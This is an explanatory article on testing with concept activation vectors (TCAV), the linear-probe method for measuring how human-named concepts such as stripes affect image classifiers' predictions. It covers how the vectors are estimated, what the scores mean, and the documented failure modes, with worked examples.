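# Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV): linear probes for human concepts in image classifiers

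## What a concept activation vector is and how it is trained

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a method for finding out how a concept that people can name, such as stripes, affects a neural network's predictions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and tried it mainly on image classifiers. The user defines the concept with example pictures, which need not come from the network's training data, and the method does not change the network. It represents the concept as a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the space of the network's internal activations that points from pictures without the concept towards pictures with it.

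An image classifier passes an image's pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the one before. The numbers a layer computes for one image are the layer's activations for that image. Together they form a vector, so the layer represents each image as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. At the end, the network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities.

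Saliency maps are a more familiar way to explain such a network. They shade each pixel according to how much a class's logit changes when that pixel changes slightly. Kim and colleagues wanted to overcome two limits of these maps. Each map covers one picture, so a user who wants to know about cats in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. The user also can't choose what a map explains. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, neither map measures how much ears matter to the class "cat".

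Saliency maps can also mislead people. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption each were to the network. The participants ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

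### Reading a concept from a layer

TCAV builds on the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer and measured how well it predicted the image's class. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, because the probes measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point they measured. The error can fall even though no layer holds information about the image that the previous layer lacked, because deeper layers rearrange that information into a form a linear classifier can use.

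Alain and Bengio noted that a linear probe can use labels other than the network's own classes. A CAV for stripes, for example, comes from a probe trained with the labels "striped" and "not striped".

A successful probe shows that a linear rule can recover the concept from the layer, but not that the network's prediction depends on the concept. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish between encoding a concept and using it. The probe's accuracy is evidence about whether the network encodes the concept, while the sensitivity (the rate at which a class logit changes when the activations move along the CAV) is evidence about whether the network uses it. For example, a network could encode the background colour in its upper layers without using it to distinguish zebras from horses.

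### Training the vector

The user starts with a set of images that show the concept and a comparison set, usually drawn at random. A small concept set is sometimes enough. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 images per concept from an image search engine, and TCAV identified arms as the most important of the concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier visualisation in which a dumbbell appeared with an arm holding it. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of images on three networks and recommended at least 60 per concept.

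Both sets then go through the network as far as the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, a layer outputs a grid with many channels at each position, which the software flattens into one vector of width × height × channels numbers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019) lists the sizes for the Inception v3 classifier as 35 × 35 × 256 = 313,600 numbers per image at an early layer and 8 × 8 × 2,048 = 131,072 at a late one.

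On these vectors the user trains a linear classifier. For activations *a* it computes

*w · a + b*,

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until the result is positive for concept images and negative for comparison images, as far as possible. The boundary is the set of points where the result is zero, and *w* stands at right angles to it, on the concept's side. Dividing *w* by its length gives the CAV, *v = w / ‖w‖*. The offset drops out, since it says where the boundary lies and only the direction matters from here on.

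With only a hundred points in a space of more than 100,000 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate them perfectly, however the labels are assigned. Alain and Bengio had warned that any probe's result is meaningless if the probe has enough features to fit random labels. A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence that the vector has captured a general pattern. That has to be tested on images held out of training.

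The comparison images can also show other concepts instead of being random. For a relative CAV, the user trains the classifier to separate one concept from another, such as brown hair from black hair, or from a pool of others, such as stripes from dots and meshes. Kim and colleagues proposed this because related concepts tend to have CAVs that lie close together, and they used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. Features that both sets share, such as being close-ups of a texture, tend to cancel, so the CAV captures a finer distinction, but it only supports claims about one concept relative to the comparison set. With two concepts, swapping the sets reverses the vector, so if moving towards stripes and away from dots raises the zebra logit, the opposite move must lower it. The vector therefore cannot show that both textures count in favour of "zebra", even if they do.

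### Checking what the vector has caught

Kim and colleagues first checked their vectors by eye. They ranked pictures that were not used to train a CAV by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and that CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. When they sorted neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. They also started with a random image and altered it step by step to activate a CAV as strongly as possible. They judged that the resulting patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies resembled those concepts.

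These checks are suggestive, and the CEO ranking is a useful hint that the vector may depend more on clothing than on job title. But Martin, who repeated both checks, warns of confirmation bias, because a person who hopes that the vector represents stripes is easily satisfied by anything striped. A good ranking also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. In one layer, Martin's vector for "banded" ranked zebra pictures remarkably well, but moving along the vector didn't raise the zebra logit for any of the zebra images tested.

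Accuracy on held-out images is stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues measured it at each layer, using a test set one third the size of the training set. Colour classifiers did well throughout the network, while object and people classifiers improved towards the later layers. Martin found similar results in Inception v3 with four colours, four textures and four kinds of scene, using 50 images for each. Texture classifiers reached very high accuracy by the fifth of eleven layers and stayed there, while scene classifiers started much lower and improved gradually. Average accuracy for colours rarely exceeded 0.9, possibly because random photographs often contain the colour in question. Martin also trained classifiers to distinguish one random set from another, and they learned nothing meaningful, so the large number of dimensions does not explain the high accuracy for real concepts.

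Some concepts become less readable relative to others in deeper layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked how readable textures were in each of the four blocks of a ResNet-50 during its training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" ranked near the top in all four.

With 30 images in each class, a split in Kim and colleagues' proportions leaves about 15 for testing, so each test image changes the measured accuracy by nearly seven percentage points. A layer may also represent a concept in a form that no linear rule can extract, so low accuracy does not prove that the concept is absent. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the accuracies as a lower bound.

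### A separating direction and the concept's own direction

High accuracy shows that a direction separates the two sets of pictures. Many directions may do that, and the choice among them depends on how one fits the vector. The TensorFlow and PyTorch implementations of TCAV default to the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine, which penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it and ignores the rest. Logistic regression gives every image some pull, weaker the further it lies on the correct side. The simplest method, difference of means, fits no boundary at all. It subtracts the average activations of the comparison images from those of the concept images:

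*v ∝ μ(concept) − μ(comparison)*.

Martin came to prefer difference of means because single images have so little effect on the vector it produces. In one test with 34 training images of stripes, Martin removed one image at a time and recomputed the vector. With difference of means, most of the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the original. The support vector machine's vector was more sensitive to removing an image, since its boundary depends on the images nearest to it.

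FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of *all* the images from the average of the concept images. The overall average lies on the straight line between the two group averages, so after scaling to unit length, the direction is the same as if only the average of the non-concept images had been subtracted. They report that FastCAV is on average about 46 times faster than the support vector machine. For EVA-02-L/14, a large vision model, computing one vector took 6 seconds, compared with about 300 for the support vector machine.

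In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that the vector that is faster to compute is also better, at least for measuring sensitivity. They take the argument from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. A linear classifier's weights reflect both the signal one is looking for and whatever the classifier must subtract to isolate that signal.

A layer with two units is enough to show it. Let unit 1 equal the concept plus some noise, and let unit 2 equal the same noise alone. The concept is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the noise is either −2 or 2. The possible activations are then:

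| | Noise −2 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | (−2, −2) | (2, 2) |
| Concept present | (−1, −2) | (3, 2) |

Unit 1 alone cannot sort these four cases, because the unstriped case (2, 2) has a higher first number than the striped case (−1, −2). Subtracting unit 2 removes the noise and sorts them perfectly, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image changes only unit 1, so it moves the activations along (1, 0), which is also the direction given by the difference of the two averages. The classifier's weight of −1 on unit 2 only cancels the noise.

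This discrepancy can reverse TCAV's result. Suppose the class logit is the activation of unit 1 plus twice that of unit 2. The concept moves activations along (1, 0), which raises the logit, but moving them along (1, −1) lowers it.

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical relative of the support vector machine, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix. If the noise is equally large in every direction, this changes only the vector's length, and Schmalwasser and colleagues use this to show when the two approaches agree. They call the assumptions strong, and noise shared by two units violates them. In the example, if each unit also has independent noise with the same variance as the shared noise, the discriminant points along (2, −1). As the independent noise shrinks, the discriminant turns towards (1, −1), while the difference of means stays at (1,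 0).

Pahde and colleagues tested this on real networks by putting known concepts into the images. They wrote timestamps onto pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and made pictures of synthetic birds whose class depended on one body part. They ran each picture through the network with and without the concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were. The support vector machine was better at separating the pictures, as expected.

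This result follows partly from the definition, since a "true direction" made of differences in activations is similar to a difference of average activations. That is still the right definition for sensitivity, which measures how the logit changes when the activations shift as the concept shifts them. But the difference of means also picks up anything that accompanies the concept in the images, so the user's choice of images matters more. In the two-unit example, if the concept images happen to contain more of the noise than the comparison images, by 1 on average, the difference of means gives (2, 1), while the classifier still gives (1, −1).

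In practice, the estimators mostly produce similar vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), who worked with images, tables, text and vision-language models in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, remark in passing that the vectors were "very similar across methods". They add that without ground truth they cannot determine which method performs best. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between their vectors and the support vector machine's ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across seven networks. That is close agreement in spaces this large, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. But it still corresponds to an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees, and the two directions in the toy example are only 45 degrees apart. The remaining difference between estimators is therefore big enough to change the sign of a sensitivity that was small to begin with.

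The evidence on accuracy is less clear than the theory. In six of those seven networks, the difference of means classified slightly better than the support vector machine, contrary to what Pahde and colleagues found, possibly because 60 images on each side are too few for a classifier to learn which noise to cancel. Pahde and colleagues still think classifier weights may be the better choice for deciding whether a picture contains the concept. The case for the difference of means looks stronger for measuring sensitivity, but users of the standard software have to change the default to use it.

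## What the TCAV score measures and whether it shows that a model uses a concept

With a CAV for stripes, the user can measure how a small step in that direction changes the zebra logit. Call one image's activations at the chosen layer *a*, and let *h(a)* be the logit that the rest of the network computes from them. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity as

*S = ∇h(a) · v*,

where *v* is the CAV and the gradient *∇h(a)* lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which *S* is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes in the class "zebra" means that for 90% of the zebra pictures, a tiny step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit.

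Suppose a layer has two units and the logit is 2a₁ − a₂². The gradient is then (2, −2a₂), and with the CAV (0.6, 0.8) the sensitivity is 1.2 − 1.6a₂. Five images of the class give:

| a₂ | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | yes |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | no |
| 1.5 | −1.20 | no |

The score is 3/5 = 0.6, which looks like a mild positive influence, but the mean sensitivity is only 0.016 because the last image's negative sensitivity nearly cancels the sum of the others. If that image had an a₂ of 15 instead of 1.5, its sensitivity would be −22.8 and the score would still be 0.6.

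Kim and colleagues note that the score could use the sizes of the sensitivities as well as their signs. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that the original method uses only the signs because nobody knows in advance what counts as a large sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues call the resulting 0-or-1 count overconfident.

The count is even less informative near the output. In many image classifiers, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient there is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score at such a layer must be either 0 or 1. It is 1 whenever the dot product of the CAV and the class's weights is positive, however small.

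The sensitivity also measures change in the logit, not the probability. If a step towards stripes raises the tiger logit more than the zebra logit, the zebra probability can fall even though the sensitivity for "zebra" is positive.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues computed scores for two widely used classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, in line with an earlier study. Race had a larger effect in layers closer to the output, while stripes affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

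These results are hard to check because nobody has an independent measure of how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes. Even the signs of bias matched what the researchers already suspected.

The captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers allow a better test. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of their four networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. They also trained one CAV on the pictures and another on the captions, with the remaining pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the picture concept scored high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the score of the picture concept. This is the best evidence in the original paper that the score follows what a network uses. It covers eight cases, since the comparison leaves out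 zebras, and in all of them the competing cue was a crude caption that the researchers had added.

The saliency-map experiment provides less evidence about TCAV because its participants never saw TCAV output. It shows a weakness of the maps, but does not show that people would do better with TCAV.

Schrouff and colleagues later asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an Inception network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants without an explanation were right 69% of the time, and those who saw concept scores for the whole class were right 65% of the time. Adding concept scores for each picture raised this to 82%. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have put class-wide scores at a disadvantage, because it concerned single pictures, many of them edge cases.

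Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 from photographs of the retina. At level 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that is more common at level 2 also scored fairly high. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and this score offered a plausible explanation. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues did not report changing the network to see whether the errors went away.

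### High scores for concepts that a network ignores

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists support for "causal probing" among TCAV's strengths. This is right in one sense, because the sensitivity is the exact effect of a tiny change in the activations. But users usually want to know what would happen if the picture had more stripes. The sensitivity shows this only if adding stripes moves the activations along the CAV. Adding stripes may move them in a different direction, for example because concepts are correlated.

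In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled if it responds to another concept besides the one it is named after. By their definition, a CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if the activations of every image with a triangle have a larger dot product with the CAV than those of every image without one. They studied this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of small objects whose colour, shape and texture they could control. In the first version, all combinations were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in each successive version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

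The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. When all combinations were equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. The network still correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not use red and that entanglement produced the high score.

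Their conclusion is plausible, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network does not need red to classify the shapes correctly. Every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still make no mistakes. Ruling this out would require recolouring the shapes and checking whether the logit changes.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, ran such a test on simpler images. Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, was a co-author. The network had to classify the bar in each image as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing only a bar's colour had no effect on the network's prediction, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

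Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

*CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]*,

the network's average output *f* when one puts the concept into the images, minus its average output when one takes the concept out, with everything else unchanged. They varied how strongly the concept went with the class, both for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object:

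| Images | Concept present in each class | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour red | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score of 0.96 and an effect of 0.47 can both be correct, because the two measures have different scales. The concept may affect the model's output for nearly every image, but only moderately. A score of 0.76 is much harder to justify for a colour that has no effect on the output.

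TCAV can also give false positives without correlation in the training data. Schrouff and colleagues used the same kind of bars but made colour independent of orientation, and their network classified every test image correctly. Colour still had a significant TCAV score in two of three layers, although Goyal and colleagues had found no false positive with balanced colours.

The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, which can explain this. The CAV of an unused concept is rarely exactly perpendicular to the gradient, so its sensitivity is small but not zero. If the remaining layers are nearly linear, this sensitivity has the same sign for almost every image, and the score ends up close to 0 or 1. When Schrouff and colleagues retrained the CAVs on resampled images, the scores of irrelevant concepts flipped between these two extremes.

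These findings also weaken a common way to validate the method, because the bar experiment shows that a network can ignore a correlation in the data while the TCAV score still reflects it. Aslam and colleagues, for example, used photographs of celebrities in which 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie. They expected a hair-colour network to use neckties as a shortcut, and took scores near 1 for "necktie" in the non-blond class as a sign that their CAVs were correct.

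### Why layers disagree

A user must also choose a layer, and different layers can give opposite results. In one Elements network, "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. The CAVs for shapes classified test images with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so poor classifiers do not explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50, stripes raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes.

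To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compared each significant score with the average score of CAVs trained on random images instead of concept images. They measured consistency across layers as |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the share of layers in which the concept scores higher than that average. Consistency is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the average and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, so layers usually agree. But in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases, consistency was 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest.

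The disagreement arises because a step along the CAV in an early layer doesn't produce the same step along the later layer's CAV for every image, as it would if the two CAVs were equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues prove that equivalence requires the layers in between to compute a linear function plus, at most, a function that repeats with the early CAV as its period. Real layers don't do this. For instance, a unit that is off for one image and on for another blocks the step in the first case and passes it on in the second. Nicolson and colleagues also found that an error remained even when they adjusted the later vector to fit the early one as well as possible. They suspect that the vectors capture different parts of the same concept, and they advise users to test several layers.

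To remove the disagreement between layers' scores, *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges the CAVs from all layers into one vector and translates it back into each layer. In GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the zebra class's score for "dotted" across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. This drop is partly by design, because the training procedure penalises differences between the layers' scores. If each layer holds a different version of the concept, forcing the scores to agree hides those differences.

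Aslam and colleagues instead propose using the score just before the final linear layer to estimate the scores at slightly earlier layers. They measure agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. Agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 over the last few layers, but it was weaker for stripes and animal classes in a ResNet-50, where it fell four layers back to 0.35 with difference-of-means vectors and 0.54 with a support vector machine. The score used as the estimate is also always 0 or 1 in each run, so it can show the direction of a concept's influence but not how many images are influenced in that direction.

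### Larger steps, sizes and edited images

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the derivative with a step of a definite length α. Their method, RCAV, computes

*p(a + αv) − p(a)*,

where *p* is the probability of the class. This takes account of curvature that a derivative misses. In the five-image example, a step of length 1 changes the logits by 0.24, −0.24, −0.56, −0.72 and −1.84. Only one image still reacts positively, so the score drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

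Pfau and colleagues tested RCAV on microscope images of lymph nodes, after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training data. They changed each test image's contrast by 3% and took the resulting change in prediction as the true sensitivity. At an early layer, RCAV ordered pairs of images correctly by sensitivity 92% of the time, while TCAV did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. At three later layers, RCAV scored 83 to 91% and TCAV 68 to 70%. On clothing images whose textures they had altered, RCAV scored 64% and TCAV 53%.

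RCAV also produced far fewer false positives for concepts that should be irrelevant, such as texture for great white sharks, but most of that improvement came from a stricter significance test. To score a whole class, RCAV still counts the signs of the effects on individual images. It also moves activations along the same CAV, so its longer step does not reduce the CAV's entanglement with other concepts.

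Schrouff and colleagues use the sizes. They borrow from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the actual one. Their score for an image with activations *a* and baseline activations *a′* is

*((a − a′) · v) × (average sensitivity between a′ and a)*.

An image scores high only if it contains more of the concept than the baseline does and the output responds to that concept along the path from the baseline to the image. The score for the whole class is the average of these image scores rather than a count of their signs. On the bar images, this method gave colour a score close to zero and orientation a score of about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

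The new score also separated concepts that TCAV could not. For the class "basketball", TCAV scored the ball, hoop, floor and jersey at 1 each, gender at 0.85 and race at 0.91. The averaged new scores ranked the ball first and the hoop second, while those for gender and race fell within the range for random vectors. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network unbiased. The results also depend on the baseline, and with few concept images in a large network the scores could shrink below 0.1%. If the baseline is the same image moved back along the CAV, the formula reduces to the difference in output between the two points, which is RCAV's step in reverse.

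Only CaCE changes the concept in the picture itself, so it doesn't assume that the CAV points the right way. But the edited pictures are hard to make. Where Goyal and colleagues could not edit images directly, they trained a generative model to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. When they generated both pictures from scratch, the estimates were close to the true values, for example 0.65 for the rooms, where the true value was 0.69. When they started from a real picture and generated only its counterpart, the estimate for the same network was 0.35. The generative model can also learn the correlation it is supposed to break, such as adding cars whenever it adds bicycles, and Goyal and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it doesn't. Training the generative model also requires images with concept labels, whereas TCAV needs only a few dozen examples.

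### A concept that TCAV missed

A medical study shows the opposite error. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet152 to classify endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. They tested the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", using 20 pairs of example sets for each. "Polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in every pair. "Instrument" was not significant, which they had expected because instruments appear in both classes.

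Another explanation method, which traces a prediction back to individual channels of the network, suggested that instruments did count as evidence for "normal". To check, Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. A pasted instrument may hide part of a polyp, which could explain some of the fall but not the rise. So the network probably does use instruments, and TCAV failed to detect this. Storås and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier may have found a poor direction for the concept.

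The study used the last convolutional layer, which in a standard ResNet152 is followed only by averaging and a linear layer. Aslam and colleagues' proof implies that each example set could then give only a score of 0 or 1, so the perfect scores for "polyp" show a consistent sign and not a strong effect. These scores were also easy to predict, since every abnormal image in that test set contained a polyp.

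Storås and colleagues showed the explanations to five gastroenterologists. Three liked the TCAV plots and two did not. One of the five thought the scores could help to check whether the model uses the right patterns, though the results with the pasted instruments had cast doubt on this.

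## How the result depends on the images that define the concept

Storås and colleagues suspected that their classifier had found a poor direction for "instrument". The example images can cause this as easily as the classifier can. In TCAV, a set of pictures defines the concept, and the user names the CAV after the set's label. But the direction depends on everything that distinguishes those pictures from the comparison images, including backgrounds, framing and other objects that often appear with the concept.

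### One concept, two datasets

If a set of images can represent a concept, two sets with the same label should give similar vectors. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a ResNet18 trained to recognise the 365 scene types in the Places365 photograph collection. They took concept and comparison images from two labelled collections, called probe datasets: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling", "box" and "rock", they trained one CAV on each dataset.

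Both sets of CAVs classified well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. (The paper's text gives 0.078, which is the median of the 32 values in its supplement.) The similarity was highest for "ceiling", at 0.267, and was −0.024 for "rock".

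These vectors come from the network's penultimate layer, which has 512 units in a standard ResNet18. With that many dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine similarity between −0.087 and 0.087, and the similarities for 18 of the 32 concepts fall in this range. The vectors do share a little, since 29 of the 32 similarities are positive.

The datasets differ in how often they include the same object and how they depict the same scene. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

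Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors but did not report TCAV scores, so their result doesn't directly show that the scores would differ. Each score in this layer would have to be 0 or 1, because only a linear layer follows. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.087 are 85 degrees apart, and their dot products with a randomly oriented gradient would have the same sign only 53% of the time. Real gradients are not random, so the scores could agree more often than that, but this isn't guaranteed.

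The choice of estimator may also explain part of the difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, whose weights also cancel noise. The two datasets probably contain different noise, so the weights could differ even if the concept shifts the activations in the same way in both.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* describes how to measure the resemblance by retraining only the network's last layer on the probe images, with the network's own predictions as labels. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is closer to the training data, Places365, but still differs noticeably from it. The advice is hard to follow for methods that need hundreds of concepts, because few large datasets have concept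 labels. It is easier for TCAV users, who can label a few dozen suitable images themselves.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

A user who explains "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network uses the bed to recognise the room. That is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for concepts on the features of a ResNet18 and measured their normalised average precision. This score reflects how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, adjusted as if all concepts and classes were equally common. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, compared with 37.5% for the Places365 classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. The gap was wider in a dataset of bird photographs, where concepts scored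 2.3% and species scored 65.9%.

A classifier can have a high AUC even when its precision is this low. If only one of 365 images shows the concept, a classifier with an AUC of 92% ranks about 29 of the others above it on average.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. But their comparison gives the classes an advantage, because a whole network was trained on them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features from the already trained network, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A network might also respond to certain beds without being able to detect beds in general. A concept's being hard to learn is therefore a reason to doubt a high TCAV score, but it doesn't prove that the concept plays no part.

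In a further study with 125 people, participants who saw eight weighted concepts correctly guessed the network's output 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images. The study tested weighted lists of concepts, not TCAV scores.

### Classifying horses without pictures of horses

A probe can be accurate on held-out images by detecting things that merely accompany the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary linear probe with, for example, 50 images that contained a horse and 50 that did not. They then trained a second probe, using as positives images without horses that the first probe had wrongly labelled "horse". Across 148 kinds of object in a ResNet50, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, although their training images never showed the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

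The two vectors for each object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of the accuracy of ordinary CAVs comes from spurious correlations. The procedure probably exaggerates this, because the first probe, which was trained on horses, is used to select images for the second. The selected images score high along the first probe's vector, which automatically makes the two vectors somewhat similar. But the second probe reached 74% accuracy without training on any horses, which shows that accuracy on held-out images can't establish that a CAV represents its concept when those images contain the same accompanying features as the training images.

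### What the comparison images contribute

A CAV points away from the comparison images as well as towards the concept images. Suppose a layer has one unit each for red, green and blue, and the unit for a shape's colour is 1 while the others are 0. If the three colours are equally common, the average activations are (1, 0, 0) for red shapes and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for random ones. The difference of means is then

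*(2/3, −1/3, −1/3)*,

so a step along the "red" vector also removes green and blue. If blue lowers a class's logit and red has no effect on it, "red" still gets a positive sensitivity.

In this example, the CAVs for two different colours have a cosine similarity of −0.5. With *k* colours, the similarity is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues observed the same pattern in Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. The CAVs for different colours had negative similarities, which were weaker in the six-colour version than in the three-colour one. They expect such patterns to be rare in photographs, where concepts are seldom mutually exclusive.

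In a harder case, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also tested rulers, dark corners and dark borders, three possible confounders that a doctor would ignore. Each concept had 70 images, and they repeated the training with 30 random seeds.

With random comparison images, the CAVs for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Nicolson and colleagues then used comparison images that the experts had labelled "absent" for the feature, which raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. The CAVs for confounders reached 80 to 90%, perhaps because confounders are visually simpler.

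The TCAV scores looked much better than these accuracies. Many of the clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers with either comparison set, and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores for the confounders were often not significant. Taken alone, the scores would have suggested that the network works much like a human expert.

Nicolson and colleagues reject that reading. When they used the "absent" images for comparison, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. They suspect this comes from the comparison images the two concepts share. With random comparison images the pattern disappeared, but the CAVs classified poorly. They conclude that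 neither set of clinical CAVs can give meaningful scores.

The similarity of 0.11 is weak evidence against the CAVs on its own. Regular and irregular structures are both vascular, so CAVs that contrast each with skin that has neither should overlap a little. A relative CAV that compares irregular structures directly with regular ones would remove the common part. The CAVs' low accuracy is a better reason to distrust them. It should also worry TCAV users more, because CAVs barely more accurate than guessing still produced stable scores that matched medical expectations.

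More accurate CAVs did not always give clearer results. The concept "ruler" appeared to count towards a prediction of melanoma at one layer and against it at a later one, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

Position enters the CAV when the software flattens a convolutional layer's grid into one long vector. The classifier gets a separate weight for each channel at each position, so the sensitivity is a sum over positions *p*:

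*S = Σₚ ∇ₚh · vₚ*.

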